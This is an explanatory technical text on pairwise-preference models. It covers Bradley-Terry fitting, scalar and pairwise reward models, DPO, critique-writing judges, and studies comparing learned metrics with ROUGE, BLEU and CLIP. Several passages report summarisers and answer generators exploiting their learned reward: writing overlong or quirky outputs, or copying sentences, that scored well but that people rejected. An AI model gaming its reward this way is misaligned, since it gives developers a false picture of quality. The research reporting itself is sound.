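The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models usually give such similar results that the choice between them hardly matters, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth's *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). They also explain how the models are related. If a person's impression of an item is the average of many small stimuli, it follows a normal distribution, which leads to the Thurstone model. If the impression is the strongest of those stimuli, it typically follows a Gumbel distribution, which leads to Bradley-Terry.

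### Finding the best scores

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. If item $i$ beat item $j$ a total of $w_{ij}$ times, the logarithm of that probability is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

plus a constant. At the maximum, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation per item:

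$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})\, \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

The left side is the number of times item $i$ won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. Fitting adjusts the scores until the two sides match for every item. Given how often each pair was compared, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total number of wins, not on which items it beat.

No general formula solves these equations, so a computer improves the strengths step by step. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance, according to the current strengths, that item $i$ beats item $j$. Zermelo's rule multiplies each strength by the item's actual wins divided by its expected wins,

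$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})\, p_{ij}}$$

and repeats until nothing changes. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, grouped the terms differently, so that each win or loss counts in proportion to how unlikely it seemed:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, p_{ji}}{\sum_j w_{ji}\, p_{ij}}$$

Newman's rule reaches the same answer as Zermelo's, in some cases over a hundred times faster. In the example with A, B and C, A's strength should be 4 times B's. If all strengths start at 1 and the computer updates them in turn, one pass of Zermelo's rule brings the ratio to only 1.57. Newman's rule reaches the exact solution during its second pass.

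The faster rule must update the strengths one at a time. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) proved in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that it may never converge if it updates them all at once. This can happen with only two items. If A beats B 8 times in 10, simultaneous updates move the ratio of A's strength to B's from 1 to 16, back to 1, and so on forever, without reaching 4, the ratio that fits the results.

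A finite best fit exists only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If an item wins every comparison, raising its score always makes the data more probable, so the score grows without limit. Newman avoids this by assuming in advance that an item's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to giving every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an item with a score of 0. An item that won all 10 of its comparisons against items with a score of 0 would then score ln 11, or about 2.40.

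*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) applies the model to a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters made 372 comparisons, and version 2 won 205 of the 261 it appeared in. The fitted strengths of the four versions, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Nobody had compared versions 3 and 4, but the strengths imply that version 3 would win 62% of the time. For the pairs that tasters did compare, the predicted number of wins was off by at most about 4, and a statistical test did not reject the model.

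### Preferences that go in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model also fails when preferences form a cycle. Suppose each pair is compared 10 times, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 7 times each. Every item wins 7 comparisons against one rival and 3 against the other, so all three have 10 wins out of 20. Since the fit depends only on those totals, it gives all three items the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

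Different scores would not fix this, because any ordering gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. An ordering that gets the other two right has a pairwise accuracy of (70 + 70 + 30)/3, or 57%, on individual judgements. A table listing the favourite in each pair would reach 70%.

Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for Bradley-Terry to hold. For any three items, the odds must multiply:

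$$\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} \times \frac{P(B \text{ beats } C)}{P(C \text{ beats } B)} = \frac{P(A \text{ beats } C)}{P(C \text{ beats } A)}$$

Preferences can violate this condition without forming a cycle. In the earlier example, people might prefer A to C only 7 times in 10 instead of the predicted 9. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit predicts the right favourite in each pair but the wrong probabilities. It gives 71% instead of 80% for A over B, 61% instead of 70% for B over C, and 79% instead of 70% for A over C.

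Cycles can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning. Readers might choose between two stories by their plots and between one of those and a third by the humour. Bradley's experience points to a similar cause. He found that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer tests well, and that when it didn't, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. However, his items were often variations on a single product. Stories differ in many more ways, so his good results may not carry over to them. (A group can also have cyclic preferences when none of its members do, because their tastes differ.)

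### Scoring outputs that nobody has judged

Fitting a separate score for each item doesn't work for open-ended generation, because developers need scores for stories that the program hasn't written yet. The method also fails for existing stories, because a training set often contains each output in only one pair, with one judgement. Every winner would then get a score of plus infinity and every loser minus infinity.

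The solution is to compute the score from the output's features, using weights that all outputs share. The team behind DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, used a very simple version. It already had 15,000 comparisons between images from earlier evaluations. For each image, the team took the vector computed by CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, and gave it a score equal to a weighted sum of the vector's entries. For two images with vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$,

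$$P(\mathbf{u} \text{ beats } \mathbf{v}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}))$$

This is ordinary logistic regression with the difference between the two vectors as its input. The team used the model to try out many settings of the generator before asking people to judge the results.

Because this score depends only on the image, it can reflect a general preference for sharp pictures, for example, but not whether a picture suits its prompt. Adding a weighted sum of the prompt's features wouldn't help, since both images have the same prompt and the extra term would cancel. The score has to depend on how the prompt's features interact with the image's, as Wu and colleagues' score does by taking the cosine between the prompt and image vectors.

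For text, developers usually start with a language model that already writes reasonable answers. The model processes the prompt followed by one output and represents the text internally as vectors. Normally a final layer turns these into probabilities for the next word. To make a scalar preference model, developers add a layer that turns the vector at the end of the text into a single number, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and output $y$. Training then adjusts the new layer, and usually the rest of the network too, to reduce the average of

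$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the output that the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood again with its sign reversed, so that a smaller value is better.

| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted chance of the actual choice | Loss | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
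| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The slope determines how strongly a pair changes the model. A pair that the model gets badly wrong has about seven times the effect of one it gets right by a gap of 2.

If 70% of people prefer one output, the ideal gap between the two scores is 0.85, and a larger gap would raise the average loss. But a single judgement doesn't show that 30% of people disagree, and a larger gap in favour of the chosen output always lowers the loss on that judgement. The model can learn moderate gaps only because people chose the opposite way on similar pairs in the data. A large network may instead memorise the training pairs, so developers monitor the loss on pairs they kept out of training.

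### What the judgements do not determine

The judgements determine scores only up to an added constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every output for one prompt doesn't change the gaps between those scores, so the loss stays the same. A poem about rain that scores 3 is not necessarily worse than a detective story that scores 5, because judges only compared outputs for the same prompt.

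In practice, the same network scores responses to all prompts, and its scores have some overall level for each prompt. That level may look sensible, but it comes from the network's starting weights and how it generalises, and no judgement confirms it.

Some uses of the score don't depend on the constant $c(x)$ for each prompt $x$. Best-of-N selection is unaffected because it compares outputs for a single prompt. When two systems answer the same prompts, the constants cancel from the difference between their average scores. In principle, reinforcement learning is also unaffected, because $c(x)$ changes the average reward by the same amount whatever the program writes. The constants do matter when a developer uses one cut-off for many prompts, for example to keep every training story that scores above 2, because the cut-off could be strict for one prompt and lax for another.

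Fixing the levels requires another kind of data, such as ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) labels some of the pairs as good, normal or bad. Its model gives each output a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and training uses the labels to shift those probabilities towards the corresponding part of the scale. The probability that one output beats another is the probability that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's.

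Such distributions can represent a cycle of preferences, although the model processes each output separately. Suppose output A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

### What the fit recovers when the model is false

Training produces scores even if people's preferences break the rule that odds multiply. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what those scores mean. Let $\omega$ be the true share of judgements in which $y$ beats $y'$, and $p$ the share that the scores predict. Apart from a constant, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the average over all compared pairs of

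$$D(\omega \,\|\, p) = \omega \log\frac{\omega}{p} + (1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-p}$$

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prediction is exactly right and grows as the prediction gets worse. The fitted model therefore makes the Bradley-Terry predictions closest to the real preferences, on average over the pairs people compared.

The developers' choice of which pairs to compare can reverse how the fit ranks two items. In the earlier cycle, each item beats the next 7 times in 10. If nobody compares C with A, the fit ranks A above B above C and predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, though people would choose A only 30% of the time. If the missing pair is A and B instead, the fit ranks B first and A last.

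When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, collecting more judgements of the same kind doesn't eliminate the error in its predictions. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that follow the model and others that don't, with the same best-fitting scores for both. As the number of judgements rose from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores approached those best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when preferences followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't.

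Pukdee and colleagues also give developers a way to judge in advance whether Bradley-Terry is plausible. The model holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing outputs are drawn independently of each other. An output's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Some datasets break this condition by design, for instance when someone makes the better output by editing the worse one. The preferences may still obey Bradley-Terry in such cases, so a broken condition is only a warning sign.

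Even if the model is correct, its training pairs must be informative about the comparisons it will later make. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple scalar models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chatbot answers. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2% accuracy. The model trained on SHP, a collection of Reddit answers, reached 78.4%, and those trained on two datasets that emphasise safety reached 74.0% and 74.8%. The safety datasets had produced larger score gaps than SHP but covered the differences between UltraFeedback's answers less well. Another preference model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

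### Models that read both outputs

A pairwise model reads the prompt and both outputs together and returns the probability that the first is better. Because it doesn't give each output a single score, it can learn cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It can also compare details directly, such as two attempts at the same joke. But its answer may depend on the order of the outputs, so developers commonly run it in both orders and average the results.

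Choosing the best of 16 outputs takes 16 evaluations with a scalar model and 120 comparisons with a pairwise model that judges every pair. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons, but when preferences are cyclic, the winner depends on how the outputs are paired.

Training a generator on cyclic preferences also requires a new goal, because there is no best output. Raheja and Pochhi describe one from game theory, which is to find a generator whose outputs win at least half the time against those of any other generator. For the three-item cycle, this generator produces A, B and C a third of the time each. A generator that always produced A would lose 70% of its comparisons with one that always produced C.

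### Judges that write out their reasons

A generative judge is a language model that states its preference in text, usually after writing a critique of the outputs. Developers can train one on the same pairs as a scalar model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examines a method in which the judge writes several critiques of the same pair, each ending in a verdict. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the person's choice and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely.

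The written reasons let people check a judgement, which a bare number doesn't. However, a judge that guesses will be right half the time, and training rewards whatever critique came before the lucky guess. Wang and colleagues used another language model to compare judges' critiques with ones that people had written for the same pairs. Among correct verdicts, they counted the critique as flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small judge trained to reason. They checked the comparing model's reliability on only 49 examples. A critique could also be sound without making the same points as the human one, so the true rates may be lower.

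Wang and colleagues then gave judges an additional reward when a correct verdict came with a critique that made the same main points as the human one. Two small judges trained this way chose correctly more often than judges trained on verdicts alone. However, few datasets include human critiques, which cost much more to collect than choices do, so Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model to predict the reward for pairs without human critiques.

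No design is clearly the most accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists results for three DeepSeek models of the same size: a scalar model, a pairwise model and one that writes critiques before giving ratings. Their averages over four benchmarks are within about 1.5 points of one another, but results on individual benchmarks differ more. On human votes between chatbot answers, the scalar model scored 68.3%, the pairwise model 65.8% and the critique-writing model 64.7%. On RMB, the critique-writing model scored 69.0% and the other two about 58%. These benchmarks mostly concern chatbot answers, and the order may be different for literary writing.

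Writing a critique also takes far more computation than producing one number. The extra computation may be acceptable when comparing a few finished systems, but it adds up when training requires judgements on millions of outputs.

### Win rate within a group

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each output, which a pairwise model or a judge that only picks winners doesn't supply. One solution is to generate a group of $N$ outputs for the same prompt, compare them with one another, and use each output's average chance of winning as its reward:

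$$R(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P(y_i \text{ beats } y_j)$$

Hamilton and colleagues discuss the same average as an intuitive rating for sports teams. The average doesn't require Bradley-Terry to be true, and it lies between 0 and 1 for every prompt. It also limits the effect of extreme scores. If a scalar model gives four outputs scores of 0, 1, 2 and 10, the top one has a win rate of almost 1, and raising its score to 100 would hardly change that.

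Besides the number of comparisons it needs, this method has the drawback that an output's reward depends on the rest of the group. Win rates average one half in every group, so the best of sixteen bad stories gets about the same reward as the best of sixteen good ones. When preferences are cyclic, the mix of outputs can also give the less preferred of two outputs the higher reward. For example, if a second copy of C is added to the three-item cycle above, A wins 70% of the time against B but only 30% against each copy of C, for an average of 43%, while B averages 57%. Training would then favour B over A, although people prefer A to B.

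### Fitting the generator directly

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate preference model and trains the generator on the pairs. Its derivation, which Raheja and Pochhi set out, begins with the usual goal of reinforcement learning from preferences. Training should raise the average reward $r$ but also keep the generator $\pi$ close to the version before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises departures from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The generator that strikes the best balance is

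$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels from the score gap, like any other constant for that prompt. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an expression that contains only the generator's own probabilities:

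$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

For a pair in which 70% of people prefer one output, the gap should again be 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, training has to multiply the probability of the preferred output relative to the other by nearly 4,800. Small changes to each word's probability are enough to do this, because the probability of a whole story is the product of hundreds of word probabilities.

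DPO is simpler and takes less compute because developers don't have to train a preference model or generate new outputs during training. It still assumes Bradley-Terry and learns only from the pairs it is given. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that methods of this kind need data covering everything the generator might produce to guarantee finding the best generator. Reinforcement learning with new outputs needs coverage only of what the best generator would produce. DPO can also overfit when each pair has a single judgement, since a larger gap always reduces the loss on that pair. A variant called IPO aims for a fixed gap instead.

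DPO is less useful than a separate preference model as a replacement for a quality metric. One can score any output using the ratio of the generator's probabilities for it after and before DPO training, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that this score is poorly calibrated when the earlier probability was very small. This is likely to be the case for highly original stories.

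## Learned models against hand-written metrics for summaries and images

According to premise 4, a fitted model predicts new comparisons better than a formula does. The most direct test is to compare their pairwise accuracy on the same pairs. Summaries were the natural first case because ROUGE was already the standard metric and a reader can check a summary against its source.

### Early experiments with summaries

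In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used an existing collection of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had four machine-written summaries and one written by a person, and five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary. Earlier studies had found that ROUGE ranks whole systems well when its scores are averaged over many articles. A reward must distinguish good from bad summaries of a single article, which is harder. On this task, four versions of ROUGE had rank correlations of only 0.26 to 0.29 with the ratings, and the best version of BLEU reached 0.32. Fewer than half of the summaries that these metrics scored as good were also good according to the workers.

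Böhm and colleagues then turned the ratings into pairs and fitted a scalar preference model that needs no reference summary. Its correlation on held-out summaries was 0.51. An earlier model with hand-chosen features reached 0.18 on the same data, which is worse than ROUGE, and one of the neural networks reached 0.32, level with BLEU. The model that scored 0.51 took its features from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, so much of its advantage came from that earlier training rather than from fitting to the ratings.

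The learned score also worked better than ROUGE as a training reward. When it replaced ROUGE in training an existing summariser, readers' average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a scale of 1 to 3, while the ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2. The test used only three readers and 20 articles.

In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues trained a preference model on a larger scale, using up to 60,000 judgements in which labellers chose the best of four outputs. The resulting summariser had lower ROUGE scores than one trained to imitate human-written summaries, but labellers preferred its summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. They also preferred its summaries to the human-written references on 96% of posts and 84% of articles.

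These figures worried the researchers more than they pleased them, because the summariser was copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Labellers even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary on 55% of posts and 60% of articles. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is very quick to check.

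Copying did keep most of the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from the imitation-trained model. But they had hoped for a summariser that could also paraphrase, and concluded there was a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the labellers evaluated. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labellers only 46% of the time (guessing gives 25%). Pairwise accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because a model that reproduces the labellers' habits gets a high score when the same labellers supply both the training and test choices.

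The experiment also included a simpler task, in which the program had to continue a passage from a book in a positive, happy tone. One version used a ready-made reward, a classifier trained to separate favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. The other used a preference model fitted to 5,000 choices between continuations, and labellers preferred this version's output for 77% of the passages. A happy scene in a novel has little in common with a five-star review, so the classifier was a poor measure of the intended tone, and a fairly small number of choices was enough to improve on it.

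### Better labels for Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the previous experiment, set out to fix the labelling. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, in large batches that left time for quality checks. Labellers went through paid training, discussed hard cases with the researchers in a chat room, and lost the job if their work was poor. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss.

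On pairs of summaries from one model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The labellers had come to apply much the same standard as the researchers, though given the margins of error, the figures don't necessarily mean they were better judges.

Under the new labels, sentences copied from Reddit posts did badly, so the earlier labellers' preference for them looks like a shortcut. For news articles, labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary, and the researchers mostly agreed with them after examining 20 cases with a large difference in ratings. In 13 of these the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references, which ROUGE uses as its standard for a good summary, were highlights from news sites, apparently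 written for readers who had already seen the headline.

### Agreement on a stronger generator

Stiennon and colleagues compared metrics on pairs in which both summaries came from the same model, so no metric could do well just by scoring the better system's summaries higher. The table shows the share of pairs on which each predictor agreed with a labeller. The first two columns are for Reddit posts. The learned model is the larger of two and has 6.7 billion parameters.

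| Predictor | Supervised model's summaries | Feedback-trained model's summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Learned preference model | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Log probability | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |

On summaries from the supervised model, which had learned by imitating human-written ones, ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance and log probability did slightly worse, while the learned model still reached 62%. Log probability picked the shorter of two supervised summaries about three times in four, presumably because every extra word lowers the total.

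Some of this decline occurred because the better generator's summaries were harder to tell apart. Agreement between labellers also fell, from about 21 points above chance to about 10. The learned model's margin over chance shrank from 20 points to 12, while ROUGE's fell from 7 points to zero. Under the bounds derived earlier, labeller agreement of 60.4% means the highest possible accuracy is between 60% and 73%. The learned model might therefore be close to the limit or still 10 points below it.

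The comparison favours the learned model in one respect, because its training data already included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from earlier feedback-trained models. A preference model fitted only to the supervised model's summaries might have declined further. But a learned metric can be refitted to newly collected labels, an advantage ROUGE lacks.

The news column shows how well the preference model transfers to news summaries, which were not in its training data. The model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other. But a rule that always picks the longer summary reached 62.4%, so length alone was enough to achieve most of the model's performance on news.

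### Selecting and training summaries with each score

Predicting which of two ordinary summaries people will prefer is easier than finding the best of a very large number. Stiennon and colleagues tested the harder task with best-of-N selection, taking the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 summaries and asking people to compare it with the reference summary. When they scored with ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller N and at a much lower level than with any of the three preference models they tried.

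The preference models had limits too. The researchers trained a series of summarisers on an earlier version of the learned score, letting each one drift further from its starting point than the last. People liked the results better at first, but with more optimisation the predicted quality kept rising while people's preference fell. Eventually, people tended to reject the summaries that the model scored highest. The worst were long and full of quirks, though they still gave the gist of the post.

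Moderate optimisation produced large gains. People preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The feedback-trained models scored slightly lower than the supervised ones on ROUGE, so a team relying on ROUGE would have rejected its best system.

The feedback-trained models succeeded partly because they wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Extra coverage was especially valuable under the 48-token limit. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted people's choices from which systems had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero to estimate how often each system would win if the lengths were equal. The preference for the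 feedback-trained models over the references fell by about 5 percentage points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. Length accounted for around a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The preference model favoured long summaries more than people did. In one test, people edited summaries to improve them. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger model and people both preferred the improved version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the model did so only 63% of the time (66% in the paper's appendix). A learned score can therefore agree with people on most pairs and still contain a systematic error that a system trained on it will exploit.

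When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model picked the original 97% of the time. ROUGE scores barely change with this kind of error. The smaller model usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, where that question would often have been appropriate.

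### Preference models for images

The first large preference models for generated images appeared in 2023. Wu and colleagues collected 25,205 choices made by 2,659 users in a public chat channel for Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, a program returned several pictures, and the user sent one back for refinement. Choosing a picture to refine is a fairly natural sign of preference, though nobody had asked the users which picture was better.

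Most choices were between four pictures, so random guessing would be right 26% of the time, and the results can't be compared with ordinary pairwise accuracies. CLIP identified the chosen picture in 33% of 5,000 test choices. A predictor of aesthetic appeal reached 31%, and the Human Preference Score reached 43.5%. People who tried to predict another user's choice were right 42% of the time. FID scores for 10,000 chosen pictures and 10,000 rejected ones did not differ significantly.

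In a later test, participants chose between two images in each of 398 pairs, one from DALL-E and one from Stable Diffusion. The Human Preference Score agreed with participants 61.5% of the time and CLIP agreed with them 56.8% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 63.5% of the time. The learned score therefore matched human choices more often than CLIP did, even with images from a generator outside its training data.

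For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) paid trained annotators to compare between four and nine pictures for each of 8,878 prompts. The annotators rated each picture for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the pictures by overall preference, which yielded 136,892 pairs. On test prompts labelled by annotators who agreed unusually well with the researchers, ImageReward picked the preferred picture in 65.1% of pairs, against 54.8% for CLIP and 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor. Annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time.

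As with summaries, the pretrained features mattered. ImageReward started from BLIP, another network trained on pictures and captions. Training on 1,000 prompts gave 63.1% accuracy with BLIP, about the same as 8,000 prompts gave with CLIP.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the metrics could rank six image generators. The researchers themselves ranked pictures for 100 real users' prompts, and ImageReward's average scores put the generators in the same order. CLIP's order had a rank correlation of 0.60 with theirs. FID's was only 0.09, since it placed their favourite, Openjourney, fifth. However, they had computed FID on captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, rather than users' prompts. ImageReward's correlation dropped to 0.77 when it scored pictures for those captions, so some of FID's low correlation may reflect the prompts. With only six generators, a few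 swapped places also change the correlation a lot.

*Social Reward* (Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues, 2024) used a third kind of evidence, from the online editing platform Picsart. Users there often rework generated pictures that others have shared, and the study counted these reuses. A picture counted as popular if it was in the top 1% for reuse or if a leading artist on the platform had reworked it. The study paired each popular picture with one for the same prompt that many people had viewed but nobody had reused. All the pictures appeared under one company account, so the popularity of individual creators couldn't distort the counts.

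The result was about 3 million pairs. A model trained on them, also called Social Reward, picked the popular picture in 69.7% of test pairs. On the same pairs, ImageReward reached 60.5% and PickScore, which other researchers had trained on choices by users of a web app, reached 62.6%. Social Reward had the advantage of training on data from the same platform as the test pairs. Its task also differs from the others, because a picture that is useful as raw material, which might be a plain background with room for text, needn't be the one people would most like to look at.

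### One aesthetic score on four datasets

Isajanyan and colleagues also ran the aesthetic predictor and CLIP on four sets of test pairs:

| Test pairs | Basis of the choice | Source of the pictures | Aesthetic score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 | Paid annotators judging quality and match | Nine generators and COCO | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| ImageReward | Paid annotators judging quality and match | Stable Diffusion | 57.4% | 54.8% |
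| Pick-a-Pic | Web-app users' own preference | Various generators | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Picsart | Reuse by other users | Picsart's own generators | 55.3% | 51.9% |

The aesthetic score is right nearly three times in four on one dataset and only slightly more often than chance on another. Which metric is better also depends on the dataset, since CLIP beats the aesthetic score on Pick-a-Pic but loses to it on the other three. A metric's accuracy figure describes how it did with particular judges following particular instructions, so it can't be quoted as a property of the metric alone.

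Isajanyan and colleagues attribute the low scores on their own data to the purpose behind the choices, which had little to do with fidelity or matching a prompt. That can't fully explain the differences in the table, because the annotators for HPD v2 and ImageReward had broadly the same criteria, yet the aesthetic score's accuracy differs by 15 points between the two datasets. A likely reason is that nine generators of uneven quality produce many pairs in which one picture is plainly uglier, while two pictures from the same generator tend to have similar strengths and faults.

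The aesthetic score is also learned, fitted to people's ratings of photographs and generated pictures without reference to any prompt. The drop to 55.3% is therefore evidence that learned scores can fail on a new population, much as formulas do.

All these results date from the early years of image generation, and many of the test pictures came from systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL-E 2, when misshapen limbs and faces were common. A preference model that was accurate partly because it spotted such faults may be less accurate on a generator that rarely makes them. ROUGE became less accurate as summaries improved, which is a reason to expect the same problem with pictures and to measure a score's accuracy again before using it on a newer generator.

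### Long answers and the choice of judge

PrefBERT is a small learned model that, like the older metrics, uses a reference answer. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained it on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, rather than on pairwise judgements. It takes the reference and the new answer together as input and predicts the new answer's rating. In effect, this replaces ROUGE's count of shared words with a learned comparison.

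They then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model to write long answers, each with a different reward. The rewards included PrefBERT, ROUGE-L and a scalar preference model 20 times PrefBERT's size, which other researchers had fitted to 80,000 pairs. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, as did four members of the team, who didn't know which model had written each answer.

| Reward used in training | GPT-4's average rating | People's average rating | Average length in words |
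|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Scalar preference model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4's ratings strongly support both learned rewards and suggest that training on ROUGE-L did harm. In the human ratings, however, the models trained on PrefBERT and ROUGE-L are nearly level. The model trained on the scalar preference model's score is far behind both because it had learned to write very long answers, which were reaching the maximum of 1,024 tokens early in training.

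PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L is probably larger than the table suggests. The table lists an overall average human rating of 3.36 for PrefBERT, which can't be right because its averages on the three test datasets were 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5. ROUGE-L averaged 3.4, 2.9 and 3.3 on the same datasets. If the datasets count equally, PrefBERT leads by about 0.35 points. However, the raters were also the people who built PrefBERT.

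People rated the scalar preference model's answers well below those of the ROUGE-trained model, so a reward fitted to people's choices can turn out worse than the formula it replaces. GPT-4's ratings didn't reflect this, presumably because GPT-4, like the preference model, favors longer answers. If Li and colleagues had relied on GPT-4 alone, the wordiest model would have ranked first.

### BLEU with better references

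The best recent result for a hand-written metric comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The study used 889 pairs of chatbot answers that real users had chosen between, and had several language models write reference answers to the same prompts. With five of these references, BLEU agreed with the users' choices 74.2% of the time. Two strong preference models agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the second). The gap is small, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Always choosing the longer answer matched the users' choices 65.1% of the time.

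This is far better than ROUGE's 57% on Reddit summaries, partly because the two answers in a pair could come from chatbots of very different ability, which makes the better one easier to spot. Many questions also asked for facts. One user wanted the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English, and the answer with the higher BLEU score shared the correct figure of 6.1 billion and the two language headings with the reference.

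The quality of the references mattered even more. A single reference from a strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was enough for over 72% agreement. With a reference from a very small model, BLEU fell to 60.9%, which is worse than choosing the longer answer. Verbose references also lowered agreement, because they contain many words that neither answer shares. BLEU's formula was the same in every case, so the good results depended on having a model that could already write a good answer. Developers usually train such models on human preferences, so some of those preferences probably reach BLEU through the reference.

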